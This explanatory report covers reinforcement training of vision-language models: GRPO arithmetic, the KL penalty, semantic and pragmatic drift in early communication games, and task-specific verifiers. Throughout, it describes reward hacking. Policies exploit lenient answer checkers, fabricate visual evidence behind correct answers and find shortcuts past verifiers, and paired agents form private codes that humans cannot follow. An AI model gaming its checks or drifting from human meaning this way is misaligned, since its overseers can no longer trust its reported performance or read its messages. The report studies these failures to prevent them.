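# Reward models that keep reinforcement training of vision-language models stable and true to meaning

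## What reward training does to a vision-language model, and what semantic drift is

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to read charts and documents, answer questions about photographs and operate software from screenshots. Developers build them mostly by training the network to continue text and describe pictures as people do. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, an automatic scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method has raised scores on tests of visual perception and reasoning, but some training runs break down altogether. It also pushes the model towards whatever the scorer measures, so the reward can rise while the model's words stop matching the picture or their ordinary meanings.

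Researchers disagree about how to fix these problems. Some want an exact checker for every task. Some would train the scorer on human judgement, reward the model for correctly reporting what is in the image, or reward agreement between its reasoning and its answer. Others doubt that a better reward is enough and would constrain the model itself. They all start from much the same training procedure, and much of what goes wrong follows from its arithmetic.

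### From picture to text

The design in the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) is typical. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, lists of numbers that describe small patches. A small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token of the size the language model uses. The question is also split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the previous Qwen generation, the patch vectors sit in the language model's context like any other token embeddings.

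The language model then generates the answer one token at a time. Given the image v, the question x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole answer y, written π(y | v, x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement training changes the distribution π, called the *policy*.

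The visual tokens, the text already written, and the habits the language model formed on text alone all influence the next word. The architecture does not guarantee that the answer will depend on the picture, so the model has to learn that dependence, known as *visual grounding*, through training.

### The training loop

An invented bar chart shows a town's yearly rainfall, with a grey bar at 30 centimetres for 2020 and a blue bar at 45 for 2021. The question is how much more rain fell in 2021, and the right answer is 15 centimetres.

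To train on this item, the software samples several complete answers, or *rollouts*, from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a text-only study, used 64 per question. Training with images often uses fewer, such as four in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) and eight in the *RECAP* experiments of Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026). A scorer then gives each rollout a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less so. The next round samples from the changed policy, so a habit that earned reward turns up more often and can earn reward again.

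The scorer may be a verifier or a reward model. A *verifier* checks the rollout against a known correct answer. A *reward model* is a network trained to score any answer without an answer key. Its training data usually consists of comparisons in which a person or another model preferred one answer to another. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as replacing a learned reward model with a rule, and adds that recent multimodal models often use both.

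The distinction is less clear in practice. For general tasks, the Qwen team combined rules with large models that judge a response against a reference answer. Such a model counts as a verifier because it has the reference answer, but it is also a neural network that can misjudge. Rules also need to fit the task. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) gives the example of "43" and "43.0", which are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different answers when the task is to transcribe a page.

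Most verifiers give an *outcome reward*, computed from the final output alone. A *process reward* scores the intermediate steps.

### What the arithmetic reinforces

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the most widely copied way of turning rewards into updates, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. Earlier practice trained a second network to estimate how well the policy should be expected to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The *advantage* of rollout i, in a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, is

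Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four rollouts on the rainfall chart receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "45 less 30 is 15" | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| "50 less 30 is 20" | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
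| "45" | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| "The difference is 15" | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The calculation divides the summed squares by four, as Kang and colleagues do. Software that divides by three gets ±0.87, with the same signs. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor as a factor that affects the estimate. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in a single round.

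If the fourth rollout were instead "somewhere from 15 to 25" and the verifier only searched for the string "15", the answer would be wrong but would still get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1. Training would reinforce it just as strongly as the correct answer in the first row, because correctness affects the formula only through the reward.

A successful answer is reinforced more strongly when success is rare in its group. With rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation increases advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If the only answer the verifier accepts on a hard question is wrong, that answer gets the strongest reinforcement possible in a group of four,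 and any correct answer the verifier wrongly rejected gets a negative advantage like the rest.

Now suppose the fourth rollout is "55 less 40 is 15". The final number is correct, but both numbers the model read from the image are wrong. An outcome reward of 1 still gives +1 to every token, including the wrong 55 and 40. Kang and colleagues criticize final-answer rewards more generally for showing whether a chain of reasoning ended well but not at which steps the model should have looked at the image again.

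When all the rewards in a group are equal, the policy learns nothing from it. Each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero), and, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes, the gradient vanishes. This happens whether the four answers are all right, all wrong and rejected, or all wrong but accepted. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group avoids this problem. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For the paper's groups of five, that is about 94% when p is one half and about 23% when p is 0.95 or 0.05. Developers therefore select questions that are likely to produce both right and wrong answers. The Qwen team, for example,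 sampled 16 responses per question and removed multimodal questions on which every response failed, as well as those with a pass rate above 90%.

Ye and colleagues gave half the reward for a correct answer and half for the required format. If all four rollouts on the rainfall chart follow the format, the rewards become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1, because they depend only on differences in reward within the group.

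The formula also does not account for whether the policy used the picture. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems for 100 steps, once with the real diagrams and once with a uniform grey canvas in place of each diagram. They then tested both versions with real diagrams. From a base of 0.175, accuracy rose by 0.238 after training on real diagrams and by 0.125, about half as much, after training on grey canvases. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey canvases produced nearly four fifths of the gain from training on real diagrams. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on seeing the diagrams during training. GRPO reinforces a *visual shortcut*, which is a way of earning reward from the text alone, as readily as it reinforces using the picture.

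### The KL penalty

Many training recipes add a second force. The *KL penalty* (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) is a cost that grows with the statistical distance between the policy and a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement training. Training then maximises reward minus the cost

β × average of log [ π(y | v, x) / π_ref(y | v, x) ]

where the average runs over answers y drawn from the current policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength. The cost is zero when the two distributions coincide.

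Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. The average log ratio is then 0.37. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.015, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model even when all the answers in a group get equal rewards, though such a group otherwise has no effect on the policy.

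Reward training can include a term that penalizes any departure from the model's old distribution, whether the change corrects a misreading or distorts a word's meaning. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reports that early recipes used coefficients of 0.04 and 0.001 for this term, and that current recipes with verifiable rewards mostly remove it. The vision-language runs in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* also omit it.

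### Three kinds of drift

The terms for how reward training changes a model's use of words come from Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. They studied a game in which a speaker model describes one of two pictures and earns a reward if a listener picks the right one.

*Structural drift* is the loss of grammar and fluency. One of their speakers, trained on the reward without a KL penalty, produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. They measure this drift by the probability that a general language model assigns to the message without access to the picture.

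In *semantic drift*, the sentences stay grammatical, but the words no longer match the picture or no longer carry their usual meaning. For example, one speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground because it had come to use "tree" to mean the ground. A general language model would penalize that sentence little, since it doesn't see the picture. To detect the change, Lazaridou and colleagues use a captioning model that takes the picture as input, and they also measure the overlap between the message and captions that people wrote for the same scene. The overlap measure assumes that these captions cover everything true of the picture, which is unlikely for a busy scene.

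*Pragmatic drift* is harder to catch because the message is both fluent and true. In one example, a speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess which picture was meant. The listener that had trained alongside the speaker chose correctly, presumably because the two had developed a private meaning for the phrase, such as a yellow hat or a darker image. Lazaridou and colleagues use the gap between the trained listener's success and a human listener's as a proxy for this drift. Chart training has no listener, but a judge model that decides the reward plays a similar role. A phrase can come to satisfy the judge while meaning something else to a human reader.

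All three are changes that occur during training. A model that misread logarithmic axes before reward training and still misreads them afterwards has a defect, but it has not drifted. Detecting drift requires comparing the trained model with an earlier version.

*Curing Semantic Drift* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic drift" in a different sense, for the way a model drifts from the image within a single long answer as the words already written come to outweigh the visual evidence. In its baseline tests of the model LLaVA-1.5, raising the limit on caption length from 64 to 512 tokens increased the share of captions that mention an absent object from 25% to 52%. Longer captions offer more chances to err, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent also rose, from 9% to 16%. The model's weights were the same for all these captions, and the paper's remedy involves no training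 either, only a change to how the next token is chosen. The two kinds of drift may well be connected, since a reward for the final answer does little to discourage drift within the answer. From here on, "semantic drift" means the change over training.

### Drift, reward hacking and collapse

*Reward hacking* means raising the *proxy reward*, the score that training optimises, without doing the intended task better. In the rainfall chart example, where the verifier searches for "15", a policy hacks the reward when it learns to reply "10, 12, 15, 18, 20". The numerals keep their usual meanings, but the model has not become better at reading bars.

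With semantic drift, the model might describe the same chart this way: "The green bar reaches 45 and the grey bar 30, so the difference is 15 centimetres." The bar it called green is blue, and the model called it blue before training. The answer and the bar heights are correct. The wrong colour did not increase the reward, but it may have spread because some successful rollouts happened to contain it and an outcome reward did not penalize it.

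In *training collapse*, the policy's performance falls and doesn't recover, or its output becomes garbled. A few hundred updates later, the policy answers every chart, including this one, with "the bar the bar the 15 the the", and the reward drops and stays low.

Training reward can rise whether a model is improving or hacking the reward, so experimenters compare it with an *oracle*, a stronger judge that stands in for what the designers want and is reserved for evaluation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a small model on chart questions, rewarding it only for format. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

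Such a comparison can miss drift, because the answers may really be improving. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems in two runs of 400 steps, and its benchmark accuracy rose from 0.175 to 0.436 and 0.453. They also tested it on pairs of coordinate plots in which the question stays the same and one visual fact changes, counting a pair only if the model read the named point correctly in both. Its score on this test fell from 0.455 before training to 0.407 and 0.413. The model was small and had a trainable vision encoder, and the effect is not universal. In a separate comparison at 7 billion parameters, training on real images slightly improved the same skill.

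Collapse is usually easy to notice. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes sudden drops in reward and sustained spikes in the distance from the reference model, as fragments of formatting markers appear in ordinary prose. The output need not be gibberish, though. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to play a card game in which the player combines numbers to make 24. The model ended up stating the same thought whatever cards were on the table, that it should append "10" to the formula. That sentence is grammatical but no longer has any connection with the picture, so the case is both semantic drift and collapse.

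Hacking can lead to drift through rollouts like the "55 less 40" example. Yao and colleagues found a real case in which a policy earned a high reward on a chart question with a correct answer and fabricated visual evidence. GRPO reinforces the fabrication along with the answer. If that happens often enough, the policy's statements about bars and axes should gradually stop depending on the chart, although this last step is an inference from the formula. Drift can also lead to hacking, since a policy whose words no longer depend on the picture can still collect reward wherever the text gives away the answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists guessing from language without using the image as a primary pattern of hacking in multimodal models.

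The evidence that hacking leads to collapse is firmer, though all of it comes from text-only mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the verifier was a trained model. After about 450 iterations, the training reward diverged from the reward that GPT-4o, serving as oracle, assigned to the same answers. The oracle's reward then fell steeply and training collapsed, while runs with a rule-based verifier, or with the same verifier before its extra training, stayed stable. *Stop Summation* (2025) traces another collapse to long, highly repetitive answers that the verifier marked correct. The first abnormal readings appeared at step 361, and by step 365 the policy had learned to do little but repeat itself. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) alternated a faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect one every tenth step was mostly enough to rescue runs that would otherwise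 have stalled, but runs headed for collapse needed it every second step.

Collapse can also occur when the verifier's verdicts are correct. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examines agents that search for information over many turns, and links the decay of their language to a persistent excess of negative over positive advantages. When a rollout in good English ends in a wrong answer, every token gets a negative advantage. With too few successful rollouts to offset this, the policy moves away from coherent language altogether.

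## Early experiments in which rewarded models lost the meaning of words

Between 2017 and 2021, several groups built games in which neural networks exchanged English messages and earned a reward when they succeeded together. The networks were small and mostly recurrent, meaning that they processed a sentence word by word while keeping a running summary of it. They had first learned English from human examples, and the experimenters then observed how training on the reward changed their English. In most of the games, the experimenters could measure the change against a standard, such as a reference translation or a human listener.

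### A guessing game in 2017

In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking*, Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas (2017) trained models to play GuessWhat?!, a game of identifying an object in a photograph. One model asks questions, a second answers "yes", "no" or "n/a", and a third, the guesser, reads the exchange and picks an object. The reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The simplest version trained only the questioner on this reward. The full version trained all three models, so the guesser, whose picks determined the reward, was also adapting to the other two models' conversations.

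Models that had only imitated human dialogues found the object in 41.7% of games. After full joint training they found it in 82.9%, close to the human rate of 84.4%, but their language got worse. When people ranked the questions from five versions by how interpretable and relevant to the image they were, the fully trained version got an average rank of 4.98, almost always last. The two best average ranks, 1.71 and 1.97, went to the versions whose guesser stayed fixed, though these won only 58.2% and 65.1% of their games.

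Typical faults were questions like "is it in front left front left front left?" and answers of "n/a" where "yes" or "no" was clearly correct. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the guesser had adapted to the shifting language and was giving reward too generously, so they deleted repetitive questions from its input. Success fell only to 81.3%, and the average rank improved to 3.53. This kind of filter catches repetition, but it would miss a fluent question whose words had changed their meaning.

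### Translating French to German through English

Human readers' rankings can show that messages have become strange, but not what the correct messages would have been. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game in which the correct message is always known. Agent A translates a French sentence into English, and agent B translates A's English into German. The sentences are captions of about 30,000 photographs, available in all three languages. The agents train on the French and German captions, and the experimenters keep the English captions to evaluate A's translations.

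For an English message E and a reference German caption D, agent A receives the reward

R = log p_B(D | E)

where p_B is the probability that B assigns to the German caption after reading the message. Nothing in this formula requires E to be English. B meanwhile learns, by ordinary supervised training, to predict the German from whatever A sends, so here too the model that supplies the reward adapts to the one that earns it.

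Lee and colleagues then tried adding a second term to the reward. The first candidate was a language-model term:

R_LM = log p_B(D | E) + β_LM log p_LM(E)

Here p_LM(E) is the probability that a separately trained language model gives to the message, and β_LM sets the weight. This favours messages that read like English, but the language model sees neither the French sentence nor the photograph. The other candidate uses the photograph I that belongs to the caption:

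R_G = log p_B(D | E) + β_G log p_G(I | E)

The probability p_G comes from an image-retrieval model, a network that matches sentences with pictures. It is high when the message fits its own photograph better than other photographs. This appears to be the first use of an image-based reward term to counter drift.

They measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the words and short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. German BLEU measures success at the task, and a fall in English BLEU measures drift. The figures for reward training are averages over three runs. The language model in this comparison was trained on WikiText103, a large collection of Wikipedia text.

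| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial translation training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Agent B only, agent A fixed | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, A rewarded for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Same, with the image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Same, with the language-model term | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Same, with both terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the plain reward, German BLEU rose by about eight points while English BLEU fell by more than half. The drift contributed little to that gain, since training B alone, with A's English untouched, produced about six of the eight points (second row). The remaining two are not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.5. The runs with extra terms kept better English and produced better German than the plain reward did, so the agents did not need to abandon English to succeed in this game. Lee and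 colleagues suggest that the extra terms helped by confining A's search to a more stable set of messages.

The two agents could still communicate through drifted messages. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. B still produced the German for an older man looking at the table, though it changed the jacket to a shirt. One model also used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions that contained "child", although no training example linked the two words. B translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for child, so the two agents shared a new meaning for the English word.

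BLEU is poor at detecting such changes of meaning. When the reference caption is "an old man in a black jacket", "an elderly gentleman wearing a dark coat" scores badly and "an old man in a white jacket" scores well. The fall in BLEU from 27.18 to 12.38 shows that A's messages had stopped resembling the human captions, but it doesn't show how much of the fall came from lost grammar and how much from lost meaning.

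The image term on its own raised English BLEU only from 12.38 to 14.20. It may have had little effect, or it may have kept the right content words in the message while the grammar broke down, since a retrieval model can match a photograph with a jumble of suitable words. Lee and colleagues favour the second explanation and point out that BLEU mainly reflects surface form. They do not report word-by-word results for that run, so the question remains open.

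They do report such results for three other settings, measured as the share of words in the human reference that A also produced. Adding the language-model term raised this share from 22% to 55% for the word "to" and from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the". The share barely changed for nouns (38% to 39%) and verbs (17% to 18%), and it fell for adjectives (32% to 21%). Much of the recovery to 21.63 BLEU therefore came from grammatical words. Adding the image term as well raised the share to 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives.

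The jacket caption shows the same pattern. With the language-model term alone, A's message was nearly fluent but left out "black", and the colour was missing from the German too. With both terms, the colour came back. Lee and colleagues also found no cases like "punk" in those runs. These results are better evidence about meaning than the BLEU scores, although exact matching still counts a good synonym as a miss.

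Adding the image term to the language model gave a two-point gain, which is modest beside standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.91 across runs. The term also raised the score by a little over one point with each of the three other language models tested. The best English score, 26.24, came from combining the image term with a language model trained on image captions, and it nearly equalled the score before reward training. Part of the protection against drift thus came from training the language model on captions.

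### Describing one of two pictures to a person

Agent B was the only listener in the translation game, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether people would still understand a rewarded speaker. The two pictures in their game were clip-art scenes, and the reward was 1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 if not. They tested each speaker with three kinds of listener on the difficult split, where the two scenes looked alike.

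The *joint listener* is a network that learned alongside the speaker. The *fixed listener* learned beforehand from human captions chosen to tell the two scenes apart, and then stayed unchanged. The human listeners made 400 choices for each speaker. All the rewarded speakers in this comparison trained with a joint listener.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain captioning, most probable words | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
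| Reward training without a KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Reward training with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Reranking of a frozen captioner's samples | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Reward training without a KL penalty made the speaker more successful with its training partner and much less successful with people. Adding the penalty recovered some of the lost success with people, but they still found the speaker harder to understand than a captioner trained without a reward. Annotators judged the plain captioner in a different session from the two fine-tuned speakers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is not in much doubt, especially since a speaker trained from scratch on the reward alone scored 0.98 with its partner and exactly 0.5 with people, the same as guessing.

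The reranking speaker did best because the reward could not alter its captioner. The captioner proposes 20 captions for the target picture, and a small additional network learns from the reward which of them to send. For a caption s and a target t, the score is proportional to

p(t | s, both pictures) × p(s | target picture)

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to choose the target after hearing the caption. The second is the frozen captioner's probability for that caption. The first factor penalizes captions that are true but generic, and the second penalizes odd descriptions. With human listeners, this speaker scored 0.86, close to the 0.87 of a system that could pick the most distinctive of several human captions.

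Reranking can only select from the sentences the captioner generates. Lazaridou and colleagues expected this to be a problem with more general language models, whose samples may not fit the situation at all. Semantic drift can also occur with a frozen captioner. The speaker that used "tree" for the ground was a reranker without the second factor. Its captioner had not changed, so the reward had presumably favoured captions that already contained the mistake.

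### When the judge learns with the speaker

When a speaker and a joint listener agree, the speaker may be describing pictures well, or the two may have settled on a code. The fixed listener predicted human understanding better. For the unpenalised speaker, its score was within a point of the human score, while the joint listener's was 20 points too high.

Lazaridou and colleagues then used the fixed listener to supply the reward as well. People's success rate with the KL-penalised speaker rose from 0.69 to 0.75, but the fixed listener's success rate with that speaker was 0.81. A second type of reranker reached 0.93 with the fixed listener and 0.86 with people. A third speaker, trained on both the reward and human captions, did no better with people than before (0.68 against 0.71). Freezing the listener prevents it from learning a private code, but the speaker can still find messages that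 happen to work with that particular listener. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) likewise notes that drift can occur when a speaker exploits statistical quirks in its listener's behaviour.

The "Mike has a hat" case came from an experiment designed to remove the other kinds of drift. The speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues then let the reward change more and more of the system:

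| Parts that learn from the reward | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| The caption chooser | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| The chooser and the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| The chooser and both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

People did better than the joint listener at the start but worse by the end. Since the captions stayed the same, the agents could only have changed which true caption stood for which visual feature. The joint listener could then infer something from the choice of "Mike has a hat" over the other captions that the words did not express. Human success fell by only four points, and most of the change in the gap came from the joint listener's improvement. *Know your audience* (2022), which trained a speaker with several listeners, froze the listeners specifically to avoid this kind of mutual adaptation.

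### Several tasks with a shared executor

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, kept joint training and changed the tasks instead. Their argument starts from a game in which an instructor sees a triangle or a square and tells an executor to "push red" or "push blue". The executor then pushes a button, and the pair earns a reward for red after a triangle and for blue after a square.

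Let a be the probability that the instructor sends the correct order, and b the probability that the executor does what the order says. The pair succeeds if both get it right or if both get it wrong, so its chance of success is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Training changes a, the probability that the instructor sends the correct order, in proportion to b − ½, where b is the probability that the executor obeys. It changes b in proportion to a − ½. The instructor therefore learns to send correct orders if the executor usually obeys, and the executor learns to disobey if the instructor is usually wrong. Jacob and colleagues prove that if a + b is less than 1 at the start, both values fall to zero. The pair then succeeds every time, but uses "push red" to mean "push blue".

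Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. The executor begins with a fair grasp of the words, but a + b is 0.9, so the instructor's error makes the executor unlearn the language. If a is 0.4 instead, the sum is 1.1 and the words keep their human meaning.

The remedy adds a second game with the colours reversed, so that a triangle now calls for blue. This game has its own instructor but shares the executor. If both instructors start with the same habits, habits that are usually wrong in one game are usually right in the other, so the instructors' effects on the executor cancel at first. The executor keeps its initial understanding while each instructor learns which order produces the right button, and then both instructors reinforce the ordinary meanings. Jacob and colleagues prove that the executor ends up obeying every order whenever b starts above one half, whatever the instructors' starting point.

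The proof covers agents each described by a single number, playing two games that are exact mirror images. Jacob and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in a richer setting, the strategy game MiniRTS, in which players build and command armies. The instructor picks one of 500 orders taken from human play, and the executor controls the units. The orders are fixed, well-formed sentences, so their structure cannot drift. Both networks, each with under three million parameters, first imitated human players and then trained on wins and losses. One executor trained under the standard rules, and another trained with three instructors under three sets of rules that made different units strong.

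To test for drift, the experimenters paired each executor with an instructor trained only to imitate people. An executor that still interprets orders in their ordinary sense should play well with this new instructor. The single-task executor won 48.4% of its games and the multitask executor won 60.7%, but the multitask executor had played three times as many games beforehand. A single-task executor that had played as many games won 59.2%. With instructors trained under three other sets of rules, the multitask executor led by 2.4 to 4.2 percentage points when both had played the same number of games. Win rates also depend on general skill at the game, so they only indirectly measure how the executor interprets orders.

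A more direct test measured how often an executor built a different kind of unit from the one it was told to build. Summed over the kinds of unit, the error rates were 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. The multitask executor's total was about a third lower but still substantial. The comparison does not include the executor before reward training, so some of these errors may predate that training.

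The word "swordman" shifted most in meaning, and the executor often took it to mean a spearman. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall under the standard rules, so an executor that misread the order won more games. The reward therefore favoured the wrong meaning, whereas the invented "green bar" in the rainfall example could spread because it did not affect the reward. Rules that make other units strong should weaken the advantage of misreading the order, which would explain why variety helps.

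*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) tested another remedy in a similar toy game, alternating phases of reward training and imitation. Without this remedy, its agents sometimes identified the correct object from an incorrect message, much as the earlier agents did with "punk".

### Later results with large models

Researchers have extended part of this work to much larger networks. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports drift in two of three text-only language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and leaves multimodal models to later work. With pictures, recent versions of the reference game give a milder result than the 2020 version.

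In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to point out objects in photographs, using a KL penalty and listener models trained beforehand. People found the right object from the untrained speaker's descriptions 75.2% of the time, and from those of the best rewarded speaker 86.0% of the time. When the reward counted only the words needed before the listener first located the object, the speaker's descriptions shrank to two words on average and human success fell to 66.8%. Another speaker, which averaged 4.4 words, did well with a machine listener but reached only 73.9% with people. Wright and Suhr take this as a sign of behaviour that people find harder to understand, which faintly resembles pragmatic drift.

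A model can learn to send shorter messages that people still understand. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter speaker to prefer the shortest description that a listener model understood, updating only the speaker. When the speaker then described the same photographs to a person over several rounds, its messages became 41% shorter and the person's success rose by about 15%. Like the pair in the "Mike has a hat" case, the speaker formed conventions, but it did so during the conversation, where the person could follow them. When training rewarded brevity but not success, a machine listener's accuracy dropped almost to chance.

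Some of this improvement may come from size, since large speakers start with a much better command of English. Both picture studies also kept the listener fixed while the speaker trained, which avoided the joint training that did the most damage in the early games. Nobody seems to have trained a large vision-language speaker jointly with its listener and then tested it on people, so it is unknown whether a better start in English would keep the speaker from losing the meaning of words.

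## The case for a separate checker for every task

In the early games, another network supplied the reward, and the speaker could learn to exploit that network's mistakes. Many tasks for vision-language models don't need a network to score answers, because a program can compare each answer with a known correct one. Some developers therefore blame unstable training largely on inaccurate checking, and propose an accurate verifier for each kind of task.

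*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* makes this case most fully. A team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained the models on a mix of tasks: solving science problems, reading documents and charts, understanding videos, locating objects and operating software. The team concluded that one weak verifier can ruin the training of every skill, even those with good verifiers.

### How the GLM reward system checks an answer

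A rollout usually contains reasoning followed by an answer, and the verifier has to find the answer to check it. Some systems ask a language model to extract it. The GLM team found that this worked for simple questions with a single-number answer but was often inaccurate across a wide range of questions, especially when an answer repeated itself or ran on too long. They instead required the policy to put its final answer between two special markers, and the verifier compares only the text between them with the reference answer.

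The comparison depends on the task:

| Task | How the verifier compares answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers within a tolerance; otherwise an exact match or a model judge | 0 or 1 |
| Physics and chemistry | A model judge if the answer has units; otherwise as in mathematics | 0 or 1 |
| Charts | Numbers within a tolerance, except years; text by exact match, then a model judge | 0 or 1 |
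| Long documents | Match of meaning, by a model judge | 0 or 1 |
| Text recognition | Edit distance | 0 to 1 |
| Locating objects | Share of boxes that overlap the reference closely enough | 0 to 1 |
| Operating software | Correct action and box overlap; exact match or match of meaning for questions | 0 to 1 |

The exception for years presumably exists because, with a tolerance of 1%, a verifier would accept any year from 2001 to 2041 when the correct answer is 2021.

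The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The reward for text recognition is

1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer string)

In the earlier example, the model answers "43.0" when the reference is "43". In mathematics the reward is 1. In text recognition it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, because turning "43.0" into "43" takes two deletions and the longer string has four characters. A policy that misreads the number as "48" also gets 0.5, since one of its two characters is wrong. Because the formula only counts characters, it can give a harmless addition the same reward as a misreading.

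On a page of 1,000 characters, one wrong digit lowers the score by only 0.001. GRPO can magnify that difference because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four transcriptions score 0.999, 0.999, 1 and 1, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if two had been completely wrong. This helps if the error is a misread digit but adds noise if it is a stray space.

An accurate verifier can still reward a lucky guess. A policy that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the GLM team rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank questions.

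Other checks apply to form. A response gets a low reward if it mixes a lot of Chinese and English or repeats large blocks of text. On tasks without a checkable answer, it gets a minimal reward if it uses the special answer markers. A text-based reward model also scores these responses on fluency and how well they follow the instructions. These checks counter structural drift but would do little about semantic drift, which leaves the language fluent.

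### Testing the verifiers

The GLM team recommends unit tests, which run code on inputs with known correct results. A verifier for the rainfall question should accept "15" and "15.0" but reject "somewhere from 15 to 25" and the list "10, 12, 15, 18, 20". Such tests cover only the mistakes a developer has thought of, and a policy in training can expose others. The team therefore advises basing the tests on the kinds of output each domain produces and revising the verifier as results come in.

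*UI-Mate* (2026), a report on models that operate software, automates much of this work. Each training task comes with a small program that inspects the computer's state after the rollout. The program must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a reference state in which the task is complete.

A program can return 0 at the start and 1 for the reference state and still be faulty. Suppose the task is to save a report as a PDF, and the program only looks for a file with the right name. It meets both conditions, but it would also return 1 for an empty file with that name. *UI-Mate* adds a second stage that stress-tests and repairs each program, to establish whether it checks that the instruction was carried out or merely agrees with the reference.

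### A run with two weak verifiers

The main evidence that a weak verifier can harm other skills is a training run described in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*. The team had carefully tuned the science verifier, but not the verifiers for two mixed categories, one of single-image questions and one of multi-image questions. On the single-image questions, the policy adjusted its outputs in ways that raised the reward but not the accuracy. On the multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly got past the verifier.

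After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and the overall score on multimodal benchmarks declined. Scores on three science-related benchmarks (MMMU, MathVista and AI2D) dropped sharply, even though the science verifier was good. The team calls this a collapse across all domains and attributes it to the flawed reward for multi-image questions.

The damage could spread across domains because they all update the same weights, and GRPO reinforces an accepted shortcut as strongly as a correct solution. The report doesn't trace which habits spread between domains. Vague answering may be one, since a lenient judge could accept it on almost any question.

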